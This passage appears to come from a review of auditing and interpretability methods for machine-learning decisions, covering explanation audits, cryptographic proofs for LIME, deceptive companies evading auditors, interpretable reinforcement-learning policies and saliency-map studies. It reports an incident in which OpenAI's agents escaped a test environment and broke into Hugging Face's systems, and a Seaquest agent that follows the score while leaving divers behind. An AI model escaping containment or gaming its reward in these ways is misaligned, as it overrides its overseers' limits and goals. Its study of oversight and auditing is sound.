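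An applicant can't apply for the same loan a hundred times at different ages, and the company can block anyone who sends too many queries. A regulator could test a few hundred pairs of applications without much difficulty. But finding an incoherent pair doesn't require reading any explanations, since the test is essentially the same as sending pairs that differ only in their postcode.

Applicants could also pool the explanations they receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers explanations that, like LIME's, describe the model only in a small region around one person. Other people can check such an explanation only if some of them fall within that region. The number of cases they need is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the region, so a region containing one person in 10,000 requires at least thousands of cases.

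Some regions are far smaller. In one geometric example with 20 features, a linear explanation that is right for more than five-sixths of its region covers at most about one person in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify explanations in such settings, and that only an auditor with more access to the model could. The result doesn't cover Shapley values and is less discouraging for tables with few features, where an explanation can apply to many people.

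### Proving which model an explanation describes

The bouncer's trick works because the company can explain a different model from the one it used. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent this. The company publishes a commitment to its model, much as Kroll and colleagues proposed for rules. With each decision, the company supplies a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof that both the decision and the explanation came from the committed model.

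LIME relies on random samples, so a dishonest company could run it repeatedly and pick the explanation the company liked best. To rule this out, the company commits to a random number in advance and the customer sends another. The software generates the samples from the sum of the two, which neither side can control. The company can also commit to LIME's settings, so that it can't change them for a particular customer.

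In tests on three standard datasets, proofs for ordinary LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and were no larger than 13 kilobytes. That is quick enough for a loan application. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees, so the tests don't show how long a proof would take for a much larger model.

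A valid proof also doesn't make LIME a better explanation. In the earlier income and debt example, LIME gave both features 0.67 or 0.91 depending on its settings, and a company could prove either result. It could also train a biased model to produce harmless-looking explanations. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and say preventing it would require a further proof of how the company trained the model.

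### Companies that recognise the auditor

A company can also give the auditor false decisions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's Ad Library, which lets regulators search for fraudulent advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators were searching for, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

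A company can hide a small gap in approval rates from an auditor by giving a few false answers. Suppose the auditor compares two groups of 200 people. Changing one answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so the company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two of the 400 answers.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors test the company's answers on cases for which they already know the right answer. The paper proves that this can't work if the company knows what the auditor expects, because it can choose answers that look both fair and honest. A public dataset therefore offers no protection against manipulation, but a private one can catch some of it.

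Godinot and colleagues hide the auditor's questions instead. The company first answers a large set of cases and commits to the answers. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the company from seeing which answers she reads. To be reasonably sure of passing, the company has to falsify answers throughout the large set. She also includes some cases, called canaries, whose real answers she has obtained elsewhere.

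Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers a company would have to falsify to hide half of the gap between racial groups in COMPAS data. It would have to falsify 156, compared with 39 in an ordinary audit. With 50 canaries, the auditor's chance of catching the company would rise from 68% to 90%. The method did much worse on a set of Twitter posts in which the smaller language group made up only 8% of the cases, with the chance of detection rising from 1.5% to 2.8%.

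These defences assume that the auditor is honest. Hiding the questions would not stop a company from manipulating the results by colluding with an auditor, which is the case that *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers.

### Opening the model and the records

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that a company can make an unfair model look fair to an auditor who relies on post-hoc explanations, even when the model's predictions are public. The obvious remedy is to let the auditor inspect the model.

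In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to audit thousands of small classifiers. They varied how much of each classifier the auditing networks could see, how many queries the networks could make and how large the networks were. More queries and larger networks helped more than seeing inside the classifier when the task was to estimate the gap between two groups. Seeing inside was decisive for detecting whether a developer had secretly substituted the response to a different input. A regulator who trusts a company's answers might therefore do best to ask for more of them, while one who doesn't should ask for access to the model. The classifiers were much simpler than many commercial systems, so what helps most could differ in a real audit.

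Companies often refuse such access to protect trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest secure research sites, or software that lets auditors run any analysis they like without copying the model. But even auditors working on site can see very little. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

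Legal powers can strengthen an auditor's position. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, and in some cases, such as biometric systems, an independent organisation called a notified body must examine the documentation before the system goes on sale. However, Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional and too time-consuming, and a court can't make a company hand over records it never kept.

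### What a readable model changes

If the lender in the example published its rule, 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ ≥ 10, an auditor could see that the second feature affects the decision. She wouldn't need a counterfactual, so there would be no measure of distance to argue about. She could also work out the decision for any applicant, including those she wouldn't have thought to test.

A readable rule helps the auditor much less while the lender keeps it secret. She can use a linear model's simple form, as in the single-query result, only if she knows the model is linear and the lender's counterfactuals are honest.

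A lender could publish one rule and use another, but this deception is much easier to catch than the bouncer's, because a published rule fixes every decision in advance. If an applicant's features add up to 10 and the lender refuses her, that refusal alone shows that something is wrong. An auditor can check a random sample of decisions in the same way. If the lender departs from its rule in 1% of cases, a sample of 300 will include at least one departure about 95% of the time, by the same formula as for random pairs. The auditor should sample decisions about real customers, since the lender could follow the published rule whenever it recognised a test.

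The lender might reply that it followed the rule but had different information about the applicant, such as an overdue account she doesn't know about. The auditor can't settle that dispute from the rule alone and would need the lender's records of the data it used.

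## How can a policy for a sequence of decisions be written in readable form?

A readable policy can look much like a readable model for single predictions. For the hypothetical sepsis patient, it might be a short decision tree that starts with blood pressure and ends in a pair of doses. Such a tree is harder to build than one for loans, because a lender can train its tree on records of which past applicants repaid. A hospital has no similar record of the right dose at noon, because the right dose depends partly on what it leads to at four o'clock and at eight.

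Reinforcement learning produces a policy for a sequence of decisions by having a program try actions, record the rewards and gradually adjust the policy towards higher returns. Gradual adjustment suits neural networks, whose parameters can change by tiny amounts, but not decision trees, where a threshold sends a state either left or right. Researchers therefore either train a network and then write a readable policy that imitates it, or search for a readable policy directly.

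*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers papers published up to 2024. It lists 54 works with policies that are readable by their form and 34 with readable imitations of policies. Half of the imitations are decision trees. The figure of 54 is probably too high, because it includes 20 works on hierarchical policies, in which one policy chooses sub-tasks and others carry them out, and only 12 of those 20 aimed at interpretability.

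### What a state and an action are worth

Both approaches use two functions that measure how good a situation is. The value *V*(*s*) is the average return from state *s* onwards if the decision-maker follows policy π. The value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average return if the decision-maker takes action *a* now and follows π afterwards. With *r* for the next reward and *s*′ for the next state,

*V*(*s*) = average of *G*, starting in *s* and following π

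*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)], after taking *a* in *s*

Suppose the sepsis system doesn't discount later rewards, so a patient who lives counts as +1 and one who dies as −1. Then 80% of patients in a state with *V* = 0.6 survive, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If *Q* for a larger dose of fluid is 0.5 in the same state, giving that dose once and then returning to the policy would lower survival to 75%.

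### Why a copy goes wrong

The simplest way to imitate a network is to record the states it encounters and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to those pairs. If the tree picks the network's action in 99% of the recorded states, that suggests an average of 0.18 wrong doses per patient over 18 decisions.

This is too optimistic, because the tree learned only from states that the network's decisions led to. One wrong dose may put the patient in a state that the network would have avoided, and the tree has no training data for it. If the tree then gets every later dose wrong, the average rises to about 1.6 wrong doses per patient, nine times as many. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in general, a copy with an error rate of ε on the expert's states can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T*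 steps, so doubling the length of treatment can quadruple the mistakes.

The severity of the problem depends on the kind of action. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem is milder when actions come from a fixed list, and a different training objective can then stop errors from growing with the length of the sequence. When an action can be any number, such as a dose in millilitres, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially, even if the system being controlled is stable.

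Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger, lets the copy make the decisions during training. The program records the resulting states, looks up what the expert would have done in each, adds these answers to the training data and fits a new copy, which therefore also learns what to do after its predecessor's mistakes. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to *T*, provided the expert could recover quickly from any single mistake.

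### How VIPER builds a tree

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which also considers how much a mistake would reduce future reward. VIPER starts with a trained network and its *Q* values.

1. The program runs the current policy and records the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the network itself, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
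2. It looks up the network's action for every recorded state.
3. It adds these pairs of states and actions to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. It gives each state the weight *w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), where the minimum is over all available actions, and draws a new sample in which states appear in proportion to their weights.
5. It fits a decision tree to the sample with an ordinary greedy method.
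6. After a set number of rounds, it tests all the trees and keeps the best.

A state's weight is the largest loss in value that a single wrong action there could cause. Suppose a state has two possible actions, with *Q* values of 10 and 9.9. The network takes the better action, so *V* is 10 and the weight is 0.1. In another state the values are 10 and 0, which gives a weight of 10. The second state therefore counts a hundred times as much, and training will use a small tree's few leaves to get that state right.

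The weight can still overstate how much a state matters. If a third action with a value of 0 were available in the first state, the weight would rise to 10, even if the tree only confused the two good actions.

Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on four simulated tasks. Two were the Atari game Pong and Toy Pong, a simplified version with a wall in place of the opponent. In cart-pole, a cart has to move so that a pole standing on it doesn't fall. In half-cheetah, a robot has to run.

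| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores for the first three tasks are the highest possible. DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER needed. However, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of the same size played Pong about equally well with and without VIPER's weights. They suggest that their network's *Q* values may have been poor, or that their different kind of tree made the weights unnecessary.

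Bastani and colleagues intended VIPER's decision tree to replace the neural network, so the tree's rules are the true reasons for the decisions, even if the tree behaves differently from the network.

### What the researchers could prove

Bastani and colleagues cared more about computers checking the trees than about people reading them. In their most complete proof, which concerns toy Pong, they wanted to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. If it does, the same argument applies from the new position, so the paddle never misses.

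The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and every leaf of the tree covers a region with straight edges, so the whole claim becomes a long formula of linear inequalities. A standard program called a solver can search for values that make the formula false.

The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it, although the tree had scored perfectly in play. The researchers traced the fault to a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one question at the top of the tree to correct it. The solver then took under five seconds to prove that the repaired tree never loses. The original network didn't fail in this case, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it failed in others.

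Their other proofs are more limited. For cart-pole, they used a linear approximation of the motion to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. They also trained a second cart-pole tree to imitate a conventional controller instead of a network. Using a more accurate approximation, they proved that this tree restores balance if the cart and pole start very close to it. For Atari Pong, they had no equations for the game and couldn't prove that the tree wins. Instead, they calculated how far a state could change before the tree's action changed. This took less than three seconds for each of five states. On a comparable network, a leading tool for checking neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of those states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

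A sepsis policy is more like Atari Pong than toy Pong because nobody has exact equations for how a patient responds to a dose. A solver could still check claims about the policy alone, such as that it never gives more than a certain dose to someone with high blood pressure, but it couldn't prove that patients survive.

### Searching for the best small tree

An imitation can also fail because the network's strategy is too complicated for a small tree. Vos and Verwer (2023) show this in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* with a game in which a figure must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and sometimes slides sideways on the ice. The best unrestricted policy often goes through the right-hand side of the lake, so VIPER's small tree used some of its leaves to copy what to do there. But the figure never reached that side when it followed the tree, and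 the tree had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

Vos and Verwer search for the best tree of a given size without imitating anything. Their method, OMDT, requires a complete Markov decision process, which is a list of all states, actions and rewards, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. A solver looks for the tree that maximises

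Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *R*(*s*, *a*), summed over all states and actions

where *R* is the average reward. The frequencies have to be consistent: the policy must leave each state as often as it starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Further constraints allow one threshold per question and one action per leaf, and set *x*(*s*, *a*) to zero unless the tree chooses *a* in *s*. The solver also calculates an upper limit on what any tree of that size could achieve. Once the best tree found so far reaches the limit, the search is over.

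OMDT was tested on 13 small tasks, with trees of at most seven questions and eight leaves. Scores were on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best policy of any size. The trees scored close to 1 in eight tasks, and the solver proved seven of the trees to be the best of their size. On the largest frozen lake, OMDT scored 0.68 and VIPER scored 0.19. VIPER did better at tic-tac-toe, scoring 0.80 to OMDT's 0.43, because two hours weren't enough for OMDT to search a task with 2,424 states.

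These results suggest that short policies are often good enough for small problems, and that imitation can make readable policies seem to lose more performance than they have to. But OMDT needs a full list of states and probabilities, and a hospital would have to drastically simplify how it describes patients to write one.

### Programs as policies

A policy can also be a short computer program, which can do arithmetic that a tree would need many thresholds to approximate. Recent work uses language models to write these programs. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a description of a game's objects and possible actions, and the model writes a program that plays the game. The model then revises the program using a record of the play and the score, and the method keeps the best version.

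In Pong, one version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost by 8 points, because the paddle kept arriving late. The next version aimed at

predicted height = current height + 5 × vertical speed

and won by 18. The language model has no part in the game itself, so a reader doesn't have to trust its account of why the paddle moved. The program made the decision, and anyone who knows a little Python can check it.

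The programs beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method for training networks, on three of six Atari games, even after PPO had trained for 20 million steps. PPO won the other three, including Pong. Revision was erratic, and 72% of the games ended with a score below the best reached earlier in the same run.

The designers' choice of language also limits what a program can express. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns programs in a small special-purpose language, warns that if the best strategy needs a loop and the language has none, the learned program may be readable but perform worse than that strategy.

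### Decisions built from past cases

Doctors often justify a treatment by pointing to similar patients. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a policy. Their system keeps a stored set of past cases with their outcomes. For each action it considers, it finds a few cases that together resemble the present situation and gives them weights that add up to 1. The predicted outcome is

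predicted value = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is the outcome of case *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight. Suppose three past patients received a certain dose and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the first two lived (+1) and the third died (−1), the dose scores 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6. The system takes the action with the highest score and can list the patients behind it.

It also rejects actions that the stored cases don't support well. In a simulated control task, the system had an average return of −1.25 when it considered only the better-supported half of the actions, and −853 when it considered all of them.

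In a test with records of more than 6,000 hospital patients, a variant of the system was about as accurate as a neural network at predicting whether doctors had used an oxygen device. The test measured agreement with the doctors, not whether patients did better.

Sun and colleagues use "accountability" to mean that a decision has a supporting basis. This requires much less than Bovens's relation between an actor and a forum, though a list of cases would give a forum something specific to question. A patient's family could ask why the system relied on someone twice the patient's age. This would be hard to answer because a neural network determines which cases are similar. The reader can check the patients and the arithmetic but not the similarity, and the bird classifier that compares parts of pictures has much the same limitation.

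Whoever maintains the records has some control over the decisions. In a maze with two good routes, Sun and colleagues could make the system favour one route by storing extra copies of journeys that used it.

### Can anyone read the results?

VIPER's Atari Pong tree has 385 leaves and is at most 16 questions deep. A patient person could trace any one move, but could hardly keep 385 rules in mind or predict how the tree would play. Kohler and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that people can always find the rules behind a deep tree's action but can't do the calculations themselves. For a sepsis tree of the same depth, accounting for 18 decisions would take up to 288 comparisons, or up to 16 for each decision.

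Their own method produces much shorter trees, written as Python programs. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player should rescue divers, but the score mostly rewards shooting enemies, and the learned program left the divers underwater. The researchers added one line that makes the submarine surface once it has a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. When they read a program for Pong, they saw that it partly followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, which works only while the two move together. They replaced the paddle with the ball in the program and didn't have to retrain anything.

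Researchers have few ways to measure how readable a policy is. Testing people is expensive, and counting a tree's nodes doesn't allow a comparison with an equation or a network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two substitutes. They use the time a computer needs to choose one action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. They first rewrite every policy as plain Python, with each addition and comparison spelled out, so that the comparison is fair. Without this step, policies of the same kind received almost the same score, however large they were.

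The study measured about 40,000 policies. Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by time, since each decision uses only one path, but a small network could be more readable than a tree when it was measured by size. This fits Lipton's warning that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. A contract requiring "the most readable policy" would therefore be ambiguous unless it specified whether someone needs to follow one decision or the whole policy.

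These measures are easy to apply and repeat, but they assume that a person reads a policy the way a computer runs it, only more slowly. The researchers checked them against conclusions from older studies of people and didn't run a new one. In the 2024 paper, 19 machine-learning practitioners did rate policies for Pong. They rated the paper's programs the most interpretable, but the ratings didn't test whether they understood the policies.

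### What readability costs

In the 2025 comparison, imitations almost always matched the network on simple control tasks, but they fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games. The kind of policy that offered the best balance varied by task. It was a small network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for Pong. None of the small policies could solve Seaquest, which has 180 inputs.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, provide more recent figures for trees with up to 1,024 leaves.

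| Task | Network's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree landed the spacecraft better than the network it imitated, perhaps because the network had overfitted. The trees for the two robots earned around half the return of the networks they imitated. VIPER's tree had lost only 4% on half-cheetah, but it was far larger, and the network it imitated scored less than half as much as the one here.

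Trees with 1,024 leaves can work well but are too big to read, so Ringer and Tokic cut them down. Their program removes the branches that the policy uses least, runs the policy again, and restores a branch if the average return has fallen too far. In a version of the landing task with continuous controls, a tree with 32 leaves kept 78% of the network's return, compared with 90% for the full tree. Each cut leaves a record of what changed and how it affected the return, which an auditor could use.

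Average return is a risky test for a policy that treats patients. A branch for a complication that affects one patient in a thousand would be among the least used, and removing it would hardly change the average, even if that patient died as a result.

### Readable rules need readable inputs

VIPER's tree for Atari Pong takes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs rather than screen pixels, which would mean little to a reader. Most of the readable Atari policies described above rely on a separate program that first turns the picture into a list of objects.

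In *ReShap* (2026), the decision trees for landing a spacecraft test position, speed and angle. The trees for Atari games test 16 features, *F*₁ to *F*₁₆, which a neural network extracts from the picture. A reader can follow every step of these trees without learning what any of the features means. *ReShap* also prints only the first three levels of its trees to make them easier to read, but reports scores for the full trees.

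A program can also combine familiar inputs into an unfamiliar quantity. Kohler and colleagues used their 2024 method to imitate an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which was to apply 27, 35 and 54 units on days 39, 45 and 80 after sowing. The resulting program copied the expert's actions exactly, but a reader would not guess the rule from its first line, which subtracts the number of days since planting from a nitrogen measurement and checks whether the result is below −17.5.

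An input can also be missing. In Seaquest, the submarine can run out of oxygen, but if the list of objects leaves out the oxygen gauge, no policy can learn to respond to it. A person reading the policy would see sensible rules about enemies and divers and might not notice the gap. Similarly, a doctor reading a sepsis tree would have to ask whether kidney function or a known allergy had been left out of the inputs, because the tree itself would not show this.

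## How is an opaque policy explained after it has been trained?

A hospital that already uses a neural network to choose doses might keep it and try to explain its decisions afterwards. Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain one action, one sequence of actions or the whole policy. A patient's family, for example, could ask why the system gave a particular dose at noon, how a bad night unfolded, or how the system treats patients in general. Readable imitations of the network, such as VIPER's trees, count as explanations of the whole policy if the network still makes the decisions.

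### What a saliency map shows about an action

Researchers often test explanations on agents (programs that follow a policy) that play old Atari games. These agents respond to a picture of the screen, so a common way to explain an action is with a saliency map of that picture. A program can make one by measuring how fast the network's scores for the actions change as each pixel changes, by blurring one small region at a time, or by covering up whole objects such as an enemy. Some networks also have attention weights that can serve as a map.

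In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined what researchers had concluded from saliency maps. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 assumed that the agent was focusing on the highlighted area, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. It is unclear what observation would disprove this.

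Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state which objects are highlighted, what the agent has therefore learned to recognise, and what behaviour this leads to. A claim in this form can be used to make predictions. For example, if an agent recognises a gap in a wall, moving the gap should move the highlighting with it.

The researchers tested such predictions by changing the game itself rather than blurring pixels. Blurring can create images that the game would never produce, and nobody knows how a network should respond to those. They used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games that let them set the position of every object, and tested three claims with three kinds of saliency map.

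The best-known claim is that agents playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, learn to aim at tunnels. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and the maps highlight it. When the researchers slid the bricks sideways, the highlighting on the tunnel weakened if it moved left and strengthened if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The highlighting seemed to depend on the tunnel's position, which doesn't fit a general ability to recognise tunnels.

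The other two claims concern Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the highlighting on the score stayed almost the same. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

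Tests also gave little support to the impression that the maps highlighted enemies more strongly when they came close, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and highlighting were weakly correlated for one of the five enemies (*r* = −0.275). When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, no correlation was stronger than 0.063 in either direction.

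In the score experiment, the saliency map correctly highlighted the score as important, since changing it affected the agent's play. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so researchers could use it to decide what to test but not to learn what the agent was doing with the score. Atrey and colleagues therefore call saliency maps an exploratory tool. They tested only three claims, on two games, and chose them partly because the behaviour looked interesting, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of such claims are false.

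### Splitting the reward into parts

Reward decomposition explains an action by what the network expects to gain from it. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey of explainable reinforcement learning, describe how it works. Before training, the designers split the reward into parts that mean something to people, such as speed and safety. The network then learns a separate *Q* value for each part *c*, and these add up to the usual one:

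*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*), summed over all parts *c*

Suppose a delivery robot can turn left or right.

| Action | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The robot turns left because a gain of 4 in speed outweighs a loss of 3 in safety. Someone who objects to the turn can see that the robot took safety into account, and can ask why it counted for so little. If safety had counted a little over a third more, the robot would have turned right, as long as its later behaviour stayed the same. The designers chose how much safety should count, so they have to justify that choice.

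The method works only if the reward can be divided into parts. The sepsis system's reward depends only on whether the patient lives, so its designers would have to add a separate part for something like kidney damage before training. The numbers are also only the network's estimates of future reward, so a chart may accurately show a low estimate of danger on the robot's left when the street there was very dangerous.

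### Trajectories that didn't happen

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) presents COViz, a tool that shows what would have happened if an agent had chosen a different action. From a given state, it displays the trajectory that follows the chosen action next to the one that follows an alternative, so viewers can see how they diverge. COViz doesn't directly explain why the agent preferred one action, but it lets people infer the reason from the outcomes. It can also show the reward components for both actions alongside the trajectories.

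A counterfactual explanation describes what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In a game, a program can find this out by returning to the earlier state and trying the other action. If a patient's family asks what a smaller dose would have done, the hospital can't rerun the treatment, so the answer has to come from a model of how patients respond, which may be wrong. This difficulty may be one reason the method has spread slowly. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

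People seem to like these explanations more than they benefit from them. *ACTER* (2024) presents a method that looks for a sequence of actions that would have prevented a failure. Participants in its user study answered ten questions, each with only one alternative sequence that would have worked. They rated the method's explanations better on every measure of quality, but the explanations didn't help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

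*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) tested a method that shows people how an agent behaves in the kinds of states it will face in use. Participants chose which of three descriptions fitted the agent's behaviour, and were right 36.38% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This was significantly better than with two other ways of choosing what to show, where participants scored below chance. The method made no significant difference in a second task, in which participants judged how good a policy was.

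Another approach is to measure how much a type of behaviour contributes to the result. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) studies simulated robots that must balance two goals, such as running fast and saving energy. Its method records the robot's movements, cuts the recordings into pieces of 20 steps and groups similar pieces, so that long leaps might form one group and short strides another. It then trains one new policy on all the recordings and further policies that each leave out one group, and compares their returns.

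Suppose that removing the leaps lowers the return for speed by 20% and raises the return for energy by 10%. If the user gives both goals a weight of 0.5, the leaps score |0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × (−0.1)| = 0.15. If both returns had fallen by 20%, the score would be 0. Rajapakse and colleagues designed the score this way because a drop in both returns may only mean that the new policy had too little good training data. A high score therefore identifies behaviour that trades one goal for the other. But the score compares small policies trained to copy the recordings, so it describes the original policy only as far as those copies resemble it.

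### Summaries of a whole policy

A policy that treats thousands of patients produces far more trajectories than anyone can watch. A summary picks out a few. One well-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for states in which the choice of action matters most. Milani and colleagues give its measure of importance as

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), over all actions *a*

If the possible doses have *Q* values between 0.55 and 0.6, the importance is 0.05 and the summary can skip that state. If they range from −0.2 to 0.6, the importance is 0.8, and the summary should probably include the state and what happened around it. The method also avoids showing several states that are nearly the same.

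This resembles the weight VIPER gives states when it builds a tree, and it depends just as much on the network's *Q* values. If the network has failed to learn that a dose is dangerous, the values will be close together, and the summary will leave out the state a doctor most needs to see.

Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, ignore the reward when they choose which behaviour to show. They argue that a well-trained agent mostly shows its expected behaviour, so they change its starting position to provoke something unusual. The program runs the policy from a random set of starting positions, then alters and recombines the positions and keeps those with the most informative trajectories. A trajectory scores well if it differs from those already in the set, both in its route and in how much of the available space it covers. The score also depends on how certain the policy was,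 measured by the average probability it gave to the actions it took. An agent that took three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would have a certainty of 0.7.

In the team's later tests, reported in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the selected trajectories represented policies in grid worlds significantly better than random ones did. For a simulated robot, the method was most useful early in training, and a simpler score worked better for policies that had trained for longer. The tests used automatic measures and no human viewers, so they can't show whether watching such a summary would help a doctor understand the policy.

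### A test of understanding with Ms. Pac-Man

Researchers have rarely checked this kind of understanding. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining agents, only 16 of which included a study with users. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that such studies often ask people only how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. They want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation.

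Towers and colleagues did this by training four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, and another for eating energy pills and then ghosts. The third earned points for every moment it survived, while the fourth lost them, so it did best by losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw 16 situations with an explanation of the agent's decision, and had to say which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

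| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two forward-looking explanations did best, which makes sense because a goal becomes apparent over many actions. But the reward forecast helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards and people could identify it from the minus signs. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, so people weren't guessing at random. They may have assumed that the network interpreted a highlighted ghost or dot as they would.

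People couldn't tell which explanations had helped them. They thought they understood the description in words almost as well as the video, but they gave far fewer correct answers with the description. When they felt very confident about an answer based on the description, they were right only 20.8% of the time. A company that chose an explanation by asking customers whether it was clear could easily pick one from which they learned almost nothing.

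The study used only one game, and each participant answered only four questions per explanation. Some participants found the instructions confusing, and the researchers didn't check whether people were still paying attention. But the task is fair, because someone who can't tell whether an agent is trying to survive or to die hasn't understood much about it.

Some researchers want measures that don't depend on users. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) expresses what an agent has learned as logical rules and measures properties such as how often each rule applies and how much two agents' rules differ. These measures are easier to repeat than a survey and can show when agents have learned the same skill. They can't replace tests like the one with Ms. Pac-Man, because a set of rules can score well and still confuse the people who use it.

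### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a policy by examining the network's internals. Some of the clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban well, although it was given no model of the game and no instruction to plan.

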